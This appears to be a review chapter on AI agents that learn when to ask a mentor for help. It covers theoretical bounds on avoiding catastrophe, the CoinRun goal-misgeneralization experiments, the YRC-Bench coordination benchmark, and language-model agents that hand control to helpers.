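Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

In ordinary learning theory, an agent's average loss per step only has to approach zero as runs get longer. An agent whose added risk averages 1/√T per step over T steps meets that standard, but in a run of 10,000 steps it faces a 1% risk at each step and has almost no chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as runs get longer.

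An agent cannot, in general, be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe if the rate at which it asks a mentor for help goes to zero. For any such agent, it has been proved that there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

In the proof, states are random points on a line from 0 to 1. An adversary divides the line into f equal sections and tosses a coin in each to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of a section but dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, where L is the steepest slope allowed. Because both actions have the same payoff at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in payoff. The agent therefore learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

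Averaged over a section, a wrong guess costs L/(4f). Suppose a run has 10,000 steps, L is 1, and there are 100 sections in which the agent hardly ever asks. It guesses wrong about half the time, at an average cost of 0.25%, so its chance of survival is

(1 − ½ · 0.0025)^10,000 ≈ 0.000004

or about 4 in a million. Ten well-placed queries would settle ten of the sections and raise the chance only to about 13 in a million.

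A hundred well-placed queries would solve this particular world, but the adversary can choose the number of sections based on the agent. It needs many more sections than queries, so that most stay unknown, but far fewer sections than steps, because narrow sections have shallow dips. With 10,000 sections in a run of 10,000 steps, a guessing agent would survive 88% of the time. Plaut and colleagues choose a number in between, roughly √(queries × steps). The table applies this choice to an agent that makes √T queries, assuming that each query settles one section and the agent guesses in the rest.

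| Steps | Queries | Query rate | Sections | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1,000 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 31,600 | 2% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 4 in a million |

The agent asks a hundred times as many questions in the last row as in the first, yet its chance of survival is far lower. The theorem would not apply to an agent that kept asking on a fixed share of steps, but that agent would never become self-sufficient.

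The theorem establishes that any guarantee has to assume some regularity in the mentor's answers. It doesn't predict that agents will fail in practice, because few real environments have a right action that varies independently at random from one small region to the next.

### Two assumptions that work only together

The central assumption of Plaut and colleagues is local generalization, which means that an action the mentor takes in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. If π^m is the mentor's policy, then for any two states x and x′

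| μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side compares two actions in state x, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor would take in x′. If L is 0.5 and the states are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's action for x′ in x changes the chance of survival at that step by at most one percentage point.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption might fail for a description that simply recorded the size. It could still hold for a description that placed the two spots far apart.

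The divided line already satisfies local generalization, since its payoffs never change faster than L. Local generalization limits the loss from each error, but the agent can still err at almost every step. The agent also needs to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class can't be too flexible.

One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of states on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The class of rules "brake if the gap is below c" has a VC dimension of 1. For a single gap, one rule brakes and another doesn't, but no rule brakes for a wide gap but not for a narrower one. The divided line allows every combination across its f sections, so its VC dimension grows without limit as the runs get longer. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is the largest number of errors that an adversary can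 force on the best possible learner.

A limited class isn't enough without local generalization either. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every error, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for some classes with a finite VC dimension.

### How the agent decides when to ask

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues build the agent through a series of reductions, each a proof that a method for one problem can also solve a harder one.

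The first layer is a default learner that predicts what the mentor would do. One version gives every candidate policy a weight and multiplies that weight by about 0.37 whenever the policy disagrees with the mentor's answer. It then picks each action with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that favour it. Ordinary learning theory assumes that the learner sees the right answer after every step. In the reduction, it sees the answer on an average of k randomly chosen steps out of T, which multiplies the bound on its errors by at most T/k. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, the bound for a suitable learner rises from d errors to at most dT/k on average.

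The second layer adds the check for familiarity:

1. The default learner proposes an action for the present state.
2. The agent searches its earlier unfamiliarity queries for the nearest state where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. If it is further away, or there is no such state, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer.

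Requiring the same action matters because a nearby state where the mentor braked says little about whether it is safe to accelerate. When the agent acts without asking, its action is one that the mentor chose at most ε away, so by local generalization it adds at most Lε to the risk. The default learner limits the number of errors, and the check limits the cost of each one. Together they keep the total added risk to at most

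Lε · dT/k

Suppose a state is a single number between 0 and 1, a run has a million steps, and L and d are both 1. Plaut and colleagues would set ε to 0.001 and k to about 31,600. The default learner then makes at most about 32 errors on average. Any of those errors could be fatal without the check, but with it each adds at most 0.1% to the risk, for a total of at most 3.2%.

The check causes few queries in this example. If the agent asks about an unfamiliar state and the mentor confirms the proposed action, the newly stored state is more than 0.001 from every state already stored with that action. A line of length 1 has room for only about 1,000 such states per action, or 2,000 for two actions. If the mentor instead picks another action, the default learner has made one of its roughly 32 errors. The check therefore triggers at most about 2,030 queries, while the default learner makes about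 31,600 random ones.

To halve the bound on added risk, the agent could make another 31,600 random queries, or it could halve ε, which would allow about 2,000 more queries about unfamiliar states. Halving ε requires far fewer queries in one dimension, but in ten dimensions it can multiply the number of unfamiliarity queries by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

When a random query occurs in a familiar state, the agent uses the answer to train the default learner but still takes its own proposed action. This suits the proof, but someone designing a real agent would have it follow the answer.

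### From survival to reward

An agent that does nothing may avoid every catastrophe and still be useless. With the third reduction, Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in their sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The result covers worlds with infinitely many states and irreversible changes, where nobody resets the agent. They believe it is the first guarantee of this kind.

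The proof compares the agent with a separate run of the mentor from the same starting point. The agent can fall behind by taking a worse action than the mentor would in its present state, or by having ended up in a worse state. To separate these, the proof adds and subtracts the reward that the mentor would get in the agent's states:

regret = (mentor's reward in the mentor's states − mentor's reward in the agent's states) + (mentor's reward in the agent's states − agent's reward in the agent's states)

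The second bracket is small because the agent rarely departs from the mentor's action. The first is harder to control, since one bad step can leave the agent in a poor state for the rest of the run. To control it, the proof applies local generalization to the next-state probabilities. This requires that taking the mentor's action from a nearby state leave those probabilities nearly the same, so each error can shift them by at most Lε.

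These shifts add up as the added risks did, to at most 3.2% in the one-dimensional example. Even if the agent lost all its remaining reward at every diversion, its average loss would be at most about 3.2% of the maximum, or about 32,000 points over a million steps with rewards between 0 and 1. In general, the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in avoiding catastrophe.

The survival result extends to reward because the agent never observes its payoffs. Its behaviour therefore doesn't depend on them, and the bound holds simultaneously for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization. This means the proof can use payoffs that track the probabilities of moving from state to state.

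### The price of each extra dimension

When a state consists of n numbers, the bound on the agent's queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and factors that depend on the policy class and the spread of the states. Dividing by T gives a bound on the query rate that scales as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows a run of a million steps with L and d set to 1. Because L is 1, one error can add at most the distance ε to the risk.

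| Numbers in a state | Query rate | Distance ε | Expected errors, at most | Total added risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.001 | 32 | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.1 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 10 | 53% | 0.28 | 1.9 | 53% |

The query rate falls towards zero as the run gets longer, but slowly. When ten numbers describe the state, the agent still asks on more than half its steps in a run of a million, and the guarantee allows a 53% chance of an additional catastrophe. Bringing both figures down to 3% would take a run of 10¹⁸ steps with five numbers and 10³³ with ten. The moon lander used in detection tests has eight readings, which would mean a query rate of 46% over a million steps.

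These are upper limits for the worst case, and an agent may do much better in an ordinary world.

The bounds in the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues allow more queries in exchange for a tighter limit on added risk. The query exponent is (4n+1)/(4n+2), which gives a query rate of 10% instead of 3% when the state is described by one number (n = 1) and the agent runs for a million steps. The corresponding factor in the bound on added risk is about 1% instead of 3%. Both versions of the bounds weaken as the dimension n grows.

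Irreversible errors don't seem to be the main reason the exponent is so large. Plaut and colleagues point to earlier work by Ortner and Ryabko, which has a regret bound with the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2), for worlds with infinitely many states where the agent can recover from any error. Both settings are difficult because an agent needs a great many points to cover a space with many dimensions.

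### Where the assumptions may fail

The agent has to start with a class of policies that includes the mentor's, but nobody can write down a simple class that is certain to include a human driver's policy. A neural network flexible enough to imitate the driver would probably have a very large dimension d, and the bounds grow in proportion to d. If d were 100 instead of 1 in the one-dimensional example, the limit on added risk would rise from 3.2% to 316%, which is useless because risk cannot exceed 100%.

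Searching a large policy class also takes a lot of computation. One version of the agent replaces the class with a finite set of policies that approximates it closely. For a million steps, this set contains up to 41 million policies when the class has VC dimension 1, and up to about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ when it has VC dimension 2. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason.

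If the gap can be any number in a range, even the simple braking rule has an infinite Littlestone dimension, although its VC dimension is 1, so an adversary who chose the gaps could force any number of errors. For such classes the proof assumes that the states are smooth, meaning that at each step no group of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed reference distribution. This is reasonable for a series of unrelated X-rays but less so for a moving car, whose next position depends closely on its present one. If the next state always falls within a region that makes up a thousandth of the reference distribution, σ can be at most 0.001. In the one-dimensional example, the 1/σ term then raises the bound for a million steps above 30, which is uninformative because a probability can't be greater than 1.

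The proofs assume that the mentor has a fixed policy and always gives the same answer in the same state, but a tired or inconsistent person does not. After one wrong answer, the simple learner that rules out candidates would permanently reject the true policy. The weighted learner would only cut that policy's weight to about 37% of what it was. But the familiarity check also stores the wrong answer, and the agent may then copy it in any state within ε of the one where it was given.

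Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so such a mistake may not count as regret. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, and an agent that does equally badly has no regret. They suggest avoiding a high-stakes application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. Kosoy uses a higher standard, comparing the agent with the best possible policy, but assumes an adviser who never enters a trap.

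The agent also has to observe everything that matters about the state. If it can't see the ice on a road, an icy road and a dry one are at distance zero, so local generalization would require the mentor's action on one to be equally safe on the other, and no choice of ε can fix this.

The distance measure is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The agent needs correct distances to earlier states, although Plaut and colleagues don't require the designer to construct the right description of a state. In the one-dimensional example, the 0.1% limit applies to each of about 32 errors. If the measure placed a dangerous state next to a harmless one in one error out of 20, about 1.6 of those 32 errors would have no limit. Practical novelty scores, which often miss changes or react late, are far less reliable than that.

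Even with a correct distance measure, the guarantee may be weak where danger begins abruptly. If one centimetre separates a safe step from a certain fall, L is at least 100 when distances are in metres. The agent can run without being given L, which Plaut and colleagues count as an advantage. But the bound on added risk is proportional to L, so a designer who doesn't know L can't work out how safe the agent will be over a run of any given length.

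## Do trained agents ask before they make the mistake?

The theoretical guarantees assume that an agent can correctly measure how far a new state is from those it knows. A trained agent has to rely on what its network and detector pick up. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues, including Plaut, the first author of the proofs, tested whether such an agent asks for help in time. They chose a change that is easy for a person to see but leaves all of the agent's skills intact.

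### The coin that moved

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a wrong goal that coincided with the right one during training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. If the coin is always at the far right during training, going to the right-hand end earns the same reward as getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents this way and then put the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level but often missed the coin.

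An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) measured this with a program that chose at random among moves and jumps to the right. The program got the coin in 55.5% of levels. A trained agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, and that lead may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for the coin.

This failure is easy to prevent if the designer expects it. The more often the 2021 researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often their agents ignored it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level also went for coins anywhere else. *CoinRun* describes another remedy, an agent called ACE that continued learning on the changed levels without reward information. It got the coin 71.7% of the time, but it first needed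 practice in the new surroundings. Asking for help is meant for changes that nobody foresaw and that the agent can't safely practise.

### Seven triggers for a question

Trinh and colleagues trained their agent on ordinary levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The overseer was a second PPO agent trained on levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the overseer's action replaced its own for one time step. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for any other outcome, such as hitting a monster or running out of time. The researchers ran each setting on 1,000 levels.

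The agent learned nothing from the answers, so the experiment tests only the decision to ask. Trinh and colleagues set no penalty for queries, because the appropriate penalty varies so much between applications. Instead, they compared how often agents with the same query rate reached the coin.

Five of the triggers use the agent's doubt about its next action. The policy network gives each action a a raw score z, called a logit, which determines the action's probability:

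p(a) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b)

The agent draws its action at random from these probabilities. It asks for help when

- the highest probability is below a threshold,
- the highest logit is below a threshold,
- the probability of the action it has drawn is below a threshold,
- the logit of the action it has drawn is below a threshold, or
- the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p(a) log p(a), is above a threshold.

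Suppose an agent has three actions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and it draws the third. The highest probability is 0.7, the probability of the drawn action is 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.11. Logits can carry extra information, because logits of 5, 3.75 and 3.05 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, −0.25 and −0.95. A rule based on the highest logit would distinguish between these two cases.

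The other two triggers are Deep SVDD detectors, which score an input by its distance from the centre of familiar inputs. One detector used the raw image, and the other used the agent's features, which are the output of the second-to-last layer of its policy network.

All seven thresholds were percentiles of scores from ordinary levels. With the rules based on actions, a threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask on almost exactly 20% of steps in the changed levels too, and the same held for other percentiles. If the moved coin had made the agent less confident overall, its confidence would have fallen below the 20th percentile on more than 20% of steps. Judged by its action probabilities, the agent was therefore about as confident in the changed levels as in the ordinary ones.

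### Help that came at the wall

Agents that asked for help under any of the seven triggers did better than agents that never asked, even at low query rates. The five action-based triggers performed about equally well. But in individual runs, Trinh and colleagues found that agents using these five triggers asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training, and rarely when they came to the coin. The researchers suggest that the agent may become unsure only when the level fails to end as usual.

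Late questions could still help because missing the coin is usually reversible. While time remains, the overseer can start leading the agent back, but each answer covers only one step. Once the overseer has moved the agent a little way from the wall, the agent may become confident again and turn round. If the mistake had been irreversible, asking at the wall would not have helped.

The detector that used the agent's features clearly outperformed the action-based rules, while the one that used raw images barely beat them. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels to stand out against changes in the background, the ground and the monsters.

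The feature-based detector made the agent ask throughout the level instead of mainly at the end. The researchers found no correlation between the agent's questions and the appearance of the coin, so the questions don't appear to be the early warning they wanted.

### Asking at random

Trinh and colleagues then tried an agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step. It clearly outperformed the five action-based rules and did about as well as the detectors. They suspect it did well because it asked more in the early and middle parts of the level, before the agent had gone wrong.

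This effect can be large. Suppose a level takes 100 steps, the agent spends ten of them near the coin, and its query rate is 20%. An agent that asks at random has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer near the coin (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An agent that asks all 20 of its questions at the wall gets no answers near the coin. Even at a query rate of 5%, random asking gives a 40% chance of at least one answer near the coin. A single answer may be enough to stop the agent from jumping over it.

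The advantage depends on help being useful at several steps. An agent standing beside the water in the Parenting gridworld can drown in one step. If it asked at random on 20% of steps, it would act without advice on the other 80%, so random asking is a poor safety measure where a single action can be fatal.

Comparing the triggers with random asking is essential because it separates the value of getting help from the value of asking at the right time. All seven triggers look useful when compared with an agent that never asks. But at the same query rate, asking when the agent doubted its actions did worse than asking at random, and using a detector to choose when to ask made little difference. In this experiment, the benefit came from having a competent overseer act on some of the steps. The BabyAI tests of advice from language models suggested the same.

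### Did the agent see the coin?

To estimate what better timing could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the changed levels, with the overseer available. Each rule determined at every step whether the agent or the overseer should act. Nobody could use these rules in practice, because training them requires experience of the change that is supposed to be a surprise.

Both rules performed far better than asking at random. They also did better than the overseer on its own, so the overseer was imperfect, and it helped to know when to leave the agent alone.

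The first rule, which used the raw image, triggered requests for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and 0% when it was absent. The second rule, which used only the agent's features, triggered requests on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. The second rule's requests tended to come near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. Coins often lay on ledges in these levels, so help with the landing often led the agent to the coin.

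Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no trigger that relies on those features could detect that the coin had moved. The inference is plausible, since an agent rewarded for reaching the right-hand end doesn't need to track the coin, and the feature-based detector didn't react when the coin moved. But the argument has several gaps.

The second rule learned what was useful for reaching the coin, so its behavior is only indirect evidence of whether the features contained information about the coin. Asking near ledges worked so well that using a faint signal from the coin may have been unnecessary. A more direct test would train a small classifier to tell from the features whether the coin is on the screen. Accuracy near chance would support the inference. The test should also cover earlier layers of the network, because information about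 an object can be present there but lost by the second-to-last layer.

The two query rates are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. If coins often lie on ledges, a rule that triggers queries near ledges should do so more often when the coin is present, but this one did so less than half as often. Its features must therefore include something that varies with the coin's presence, even if that is only the level's layout or the agent's progress through it.

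The image-based detector was only slightly better than the action-based rules even though its input included the coin's pixels, so a missing representation can't explain its weak result either. To detect a change, a detector needs information about the change in its input and a score that gives that information enough weight.

Trinh and colleagues blame PPO for failing to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward, and conclude that a trigger must suit the algorithm that trained the agent. They tested only PPO, so they could not compare it with other algorithms. The training levels are at least as likely a cause. Agents learn to go for the coin when its position varies in training, so they can represent it when that helps them earn reward. On the original levels, the coin was relevant to the reward but redundant, because the wall was always in the same place.

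This redundancy is a serious problem for agents that are meant to ask for guidance in unfamiliar states. The goal misgeneralizes because two features always occurred together in training, and for the same reason the agent may track only one of them. It is then least likely to notice a change in the feature that separates the right goal from the wrong one.

### The same question in 19 environments

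One game can't show whether this is a general pattern. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test in which an agent, the novice, shares control with an overseer, the expert. At each step a rule decides which of them acts, so the agent can take control back as well as give it up. The published version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), defines the hard part as learning to work with an expert without any contact with that expert during training.

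The agent first masters a set of training tasks alone. It then faces different tasks with an expert available.

| Test suite | Environments | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (gridworlds) | 3 | Small grids | Larger grids |
| Procgen (video games) | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels |
| CLIPort (simulated robot arm) | 5 | Familiar shapes and colours | New shapes and colours |

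CoinRun is one of the 11 video games, but the benchmark makes the levels harder instead of moving the coin. It therefore tests whether an agent can tell that a task is beyond its skill, and provides little evidence about goal misgeneralization.

The expert also makes the situation less familiar, because its actions can take the agent to places it would never have reached alone, and the agent has had no chance to learn what the expert tends to do. In the gridworlds and video games, the experts were PPO agents trained on the test tasks. For the robot arm, they were programs with hand-written rules.

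### What a question costs

Unlike the CoinRun experiment, the benchmark charges for help. In a step where the expert acts, the agent's net reward is

r = R(s, a) − α · R̄

and when the agent acts alone it is simply R(s, a). (The formula in the February 2025 version leaves out this condition, although the surrounding text implies it.) R̄ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks, and α is a price between 0 and 1. At a price of 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert ends up with a net reward of about zero.

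Users will disagree about how large the penalty for asking should be, so Danesh and colleagues test each rule at six penalties from 1/6 to 1. They plot each rule's average net reward against the penalty and score the rule by the area under the curve. Suppose an expert earns 8 points over 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.08, and the agent alone earns 5. A third rule asks on 30 of the 100 steps and earns 7.

| Rule | Net reward at α = 1/6 | At α = 1/2 | At α = 1 | Area under the curve |
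|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Ask on 30 steps | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Always ask | 6.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

The rule that sometimes asks has the best score, although always asking is slightly better at the lowest penalty for asking and never asking is better at the highest. If a rule behaves the same at every penalty, its net reward falls linearly as α rises. Ranking such rules by area therefore gives the same order as ranking them by net reward at a single penalty of 7/12.

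That penalty for asking is high for a safety measure. If failing a task means losing everything the expert would have earned, then in a task of 100 steps one failure loses as much reward as 100/α queries. The benchmark's values of α thus make a failure as bad as 100 to 600 queries. Making a failure as bad as 5,000 queries would require an α of 0.02, and always asking would then earn the highest net reward in the example, 7.8 against 7.0 and 5.0. A good score in this benchmark means that an agent uses help efficiently, but not that it is safe enough for work in which errors are irreversible.

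### Choosing a threshold without seeing the test

Every trigger needs a setting, such as a threshold or a probability of asking, which the designer has to choose before the agent encounters the test tasks or the expert. Danesh and colleagues choose the setting by simulating this situation with a weaker copy of the agent.

| Role | In the real test | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The novice | A weakened novice |
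| Expert | The real expert | The novice |
| Tasks | Test tasks | Training tasks |

The weakened novice goes through the same training as the full novice, but stops earlier. For the robot arm, it learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. Ideally, it would score as badly on the training tasks as the full novice does on the test tasks, but Danesh and colleagues only required it to earn at most half of what the full novice earned on the training tasks and at most five times what the full novice earned on the test tasks. If the full novice earned 8 in training and 2 in the test, a weakened novice that earned 4 in training would pass, although the ideal score would be 2. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't meet these limits.

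The method also requires someone to know how badly the novice does on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, since nobody can predict the effect of a change without knowing something about its size. But this information may not be available for an agent released into untested surroundings.

The rehearsal also poses a problem for novelty detectors in particular, because it simulates a lack of skill rather than unfamiliar surroundings. The weakened novice performs badly, but on the same kind of task from which the detector learned what is normal. The detector may therefore find little to flag in the rehearsal, even if it would work well in the real test. Methods that measure doubt about actions don't have this problem, because a half-trained network may well be uncertain which action to take.

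### Detectors against chance and against the oracle

Danesh and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 2,600 rules, produced by 23 methods. Three methods need no tuning: always ask, never ask, and toss a fair coin at each step. Another asks at random with a tuned probability. Five use the agent's uncertainty about its actions, much as in the CoinRun experiment. Seven use Deep SVDD on the raw observation, the agent's features, its action probabilities, or any combination of these. The last seven take the same inputs but learn on the test tasks with the expert present. Danesh and colleagues call these the oracle because they use information unavailable in practice.

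Apart from the oracle, no method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Tuned random asking was among the strongest methods and beat more sophisticated ones in several environments, so the strong results of random asking in CoinRun were not peculiar to that game. Methods tuned in the rehearsal came first in 14 environments. In the other five, the best method was an untuned rule: always asking, never asking, or deciding by coin toss.

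The oracle still performed much better than the practical methods. In a task where the robot arm packs pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83 and the best practical method scored 0.73. In the other four robot tasks, the oracle led by 21% to 40%.

To find the cause, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of each environment's best method at a time. Choosing its setting with the real test instead of the rehearsal made little difference, except in CoinRun and a boss-fighting game. Letting it choose from the oracle's rules instead of its own led to substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple. For example, it can't express "ask near a ledge if the coin is below", but a neural network can.

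This diagnosis is incomplete, because the oracle differs from the practical methods in two ways. It can represent more complicated rules, and it was trained on the test tasks with the expert. A complicated rule trained without that access might do no better than a threshold. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the same kind of network only in the rehearsal, which the benchmark's software allows, or by choosing a simple threshold using the test tasks. Choosing a threshold with the real test gives only small gains, which suggests that the simplicity of thresholds does limit performance, but doesn't show how much of the gap a more complicated rule could close without training on the test tasks.

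In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle did better with the raw observation than with only the agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this to mean that an agent trained only to act alone learns little usable information about its own uncertainty. This supports part of what Trinh and colleagues concluded from the moved coin, that an agent's features can be a poor basis for deciding when to ask, whether or not they omit one particular object.

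In the February version, triggers based on the agent's uncertainty about its actions clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues revised this comparison for publication. They had also not tuned Deep SVDD beyond a software library's default settings. The result is a reason to try simple triggers first, but it doesn't settle how well novelty detection works in general, because several other novelty scores exist.

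Practical triggers came close to the oracle in three environments. In one gridworld, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the best trigger was to ask for help when the highest logit was low. In a climbing game, rules based on action probabilities or logits were statistically indistinguishable from the oracle. Under these rules, the agent tackled difficult but familiar obstacles itself and called the expert for new kinds of gaps.

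The third case, LavaGap, is the most relevant to safety. The agent must cross a grid through a gap in a strip of lava, and touching the lava is fatal. The two triggers that came closest to the oracle were Deep SVDD, with the agent's features and action probabilities as input, and a small margin between the two most probable actions. Danesh and colleagues explain that the lava separates places where the agent moves confidently from places where it is unsure. An agent can therefore ask in time if it is unsure near the danger, but in the moved-coin levels it was confident at the decisive point.

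The experts in these experiments never tire, and each question carries a fixed penalty. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that human experts vary more and have biases, and that the real burden of asking depends on the context. Their tasks also end and restart, so the benchmark doesn't measure how an agent's questions change over a long period of use.

### Language-model agents that call for help

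Agents built on language models can ask for help in words, but their reason for asking may be unrelated to novelty. The robots that Ren and colleagues tested asked questions when a task was ambiguous, so they would also have asked in a familiar scene with two suitable bowls.

In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a language model takes over from a decision model that starts to repeat itself. The researchers varied how many steps the language model kept control for, using the same 60 tasks each time.

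| Steps per takeover | Tasks completed | Requests to the language model | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 of 60 | 899 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 53 of 60 | 833 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 50 of 60 | 910 | 15.2 |

Chance could explain the differences in completed tasks, but the number of takeovers changed much more, falling from 887 with one step of help to 412 with two. The decision model evidently often got stuck again after a single step of help, much as the CoinRun agent might turn back towards the wall.

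A trigger based on repetition is almost the reverse of Parenting's count, because the agent acts alone at first and asks only after it has looped. This lets it escape loops with few requests for help, but doesn't protect against an irreversible first step.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) examined a different kind of request, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and could hand over some of the movement to a separate control policy. In a random sample of 40 calls, 33 clearly asked the policy to recover from a disruption, six were ambiguous and one was not a request for recovery. Most of these calls therefore came after something had gone wrong. The policy carries out movements but doesn't judge whether Astra's plan is safe.

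Access to such help did not always improve results. With one control policy, the combination of Astra and the policy did better than either alone on 10 tasks, but worse than the better of the two on 13. It also failed in 59 episodes that Astra had completed without help. With another policy, the combination did better than either alone on eight tasks and worse than the better of the two on 11.

Neither set of numbers measures how often a language-model agent asks a person before it acts in an unfamiliar state. To measure that, researchers would have to record, for each request, how unfamiliar the state was and whether the agent had already made an error, then compare the agent with one that asks just as often but at random times.
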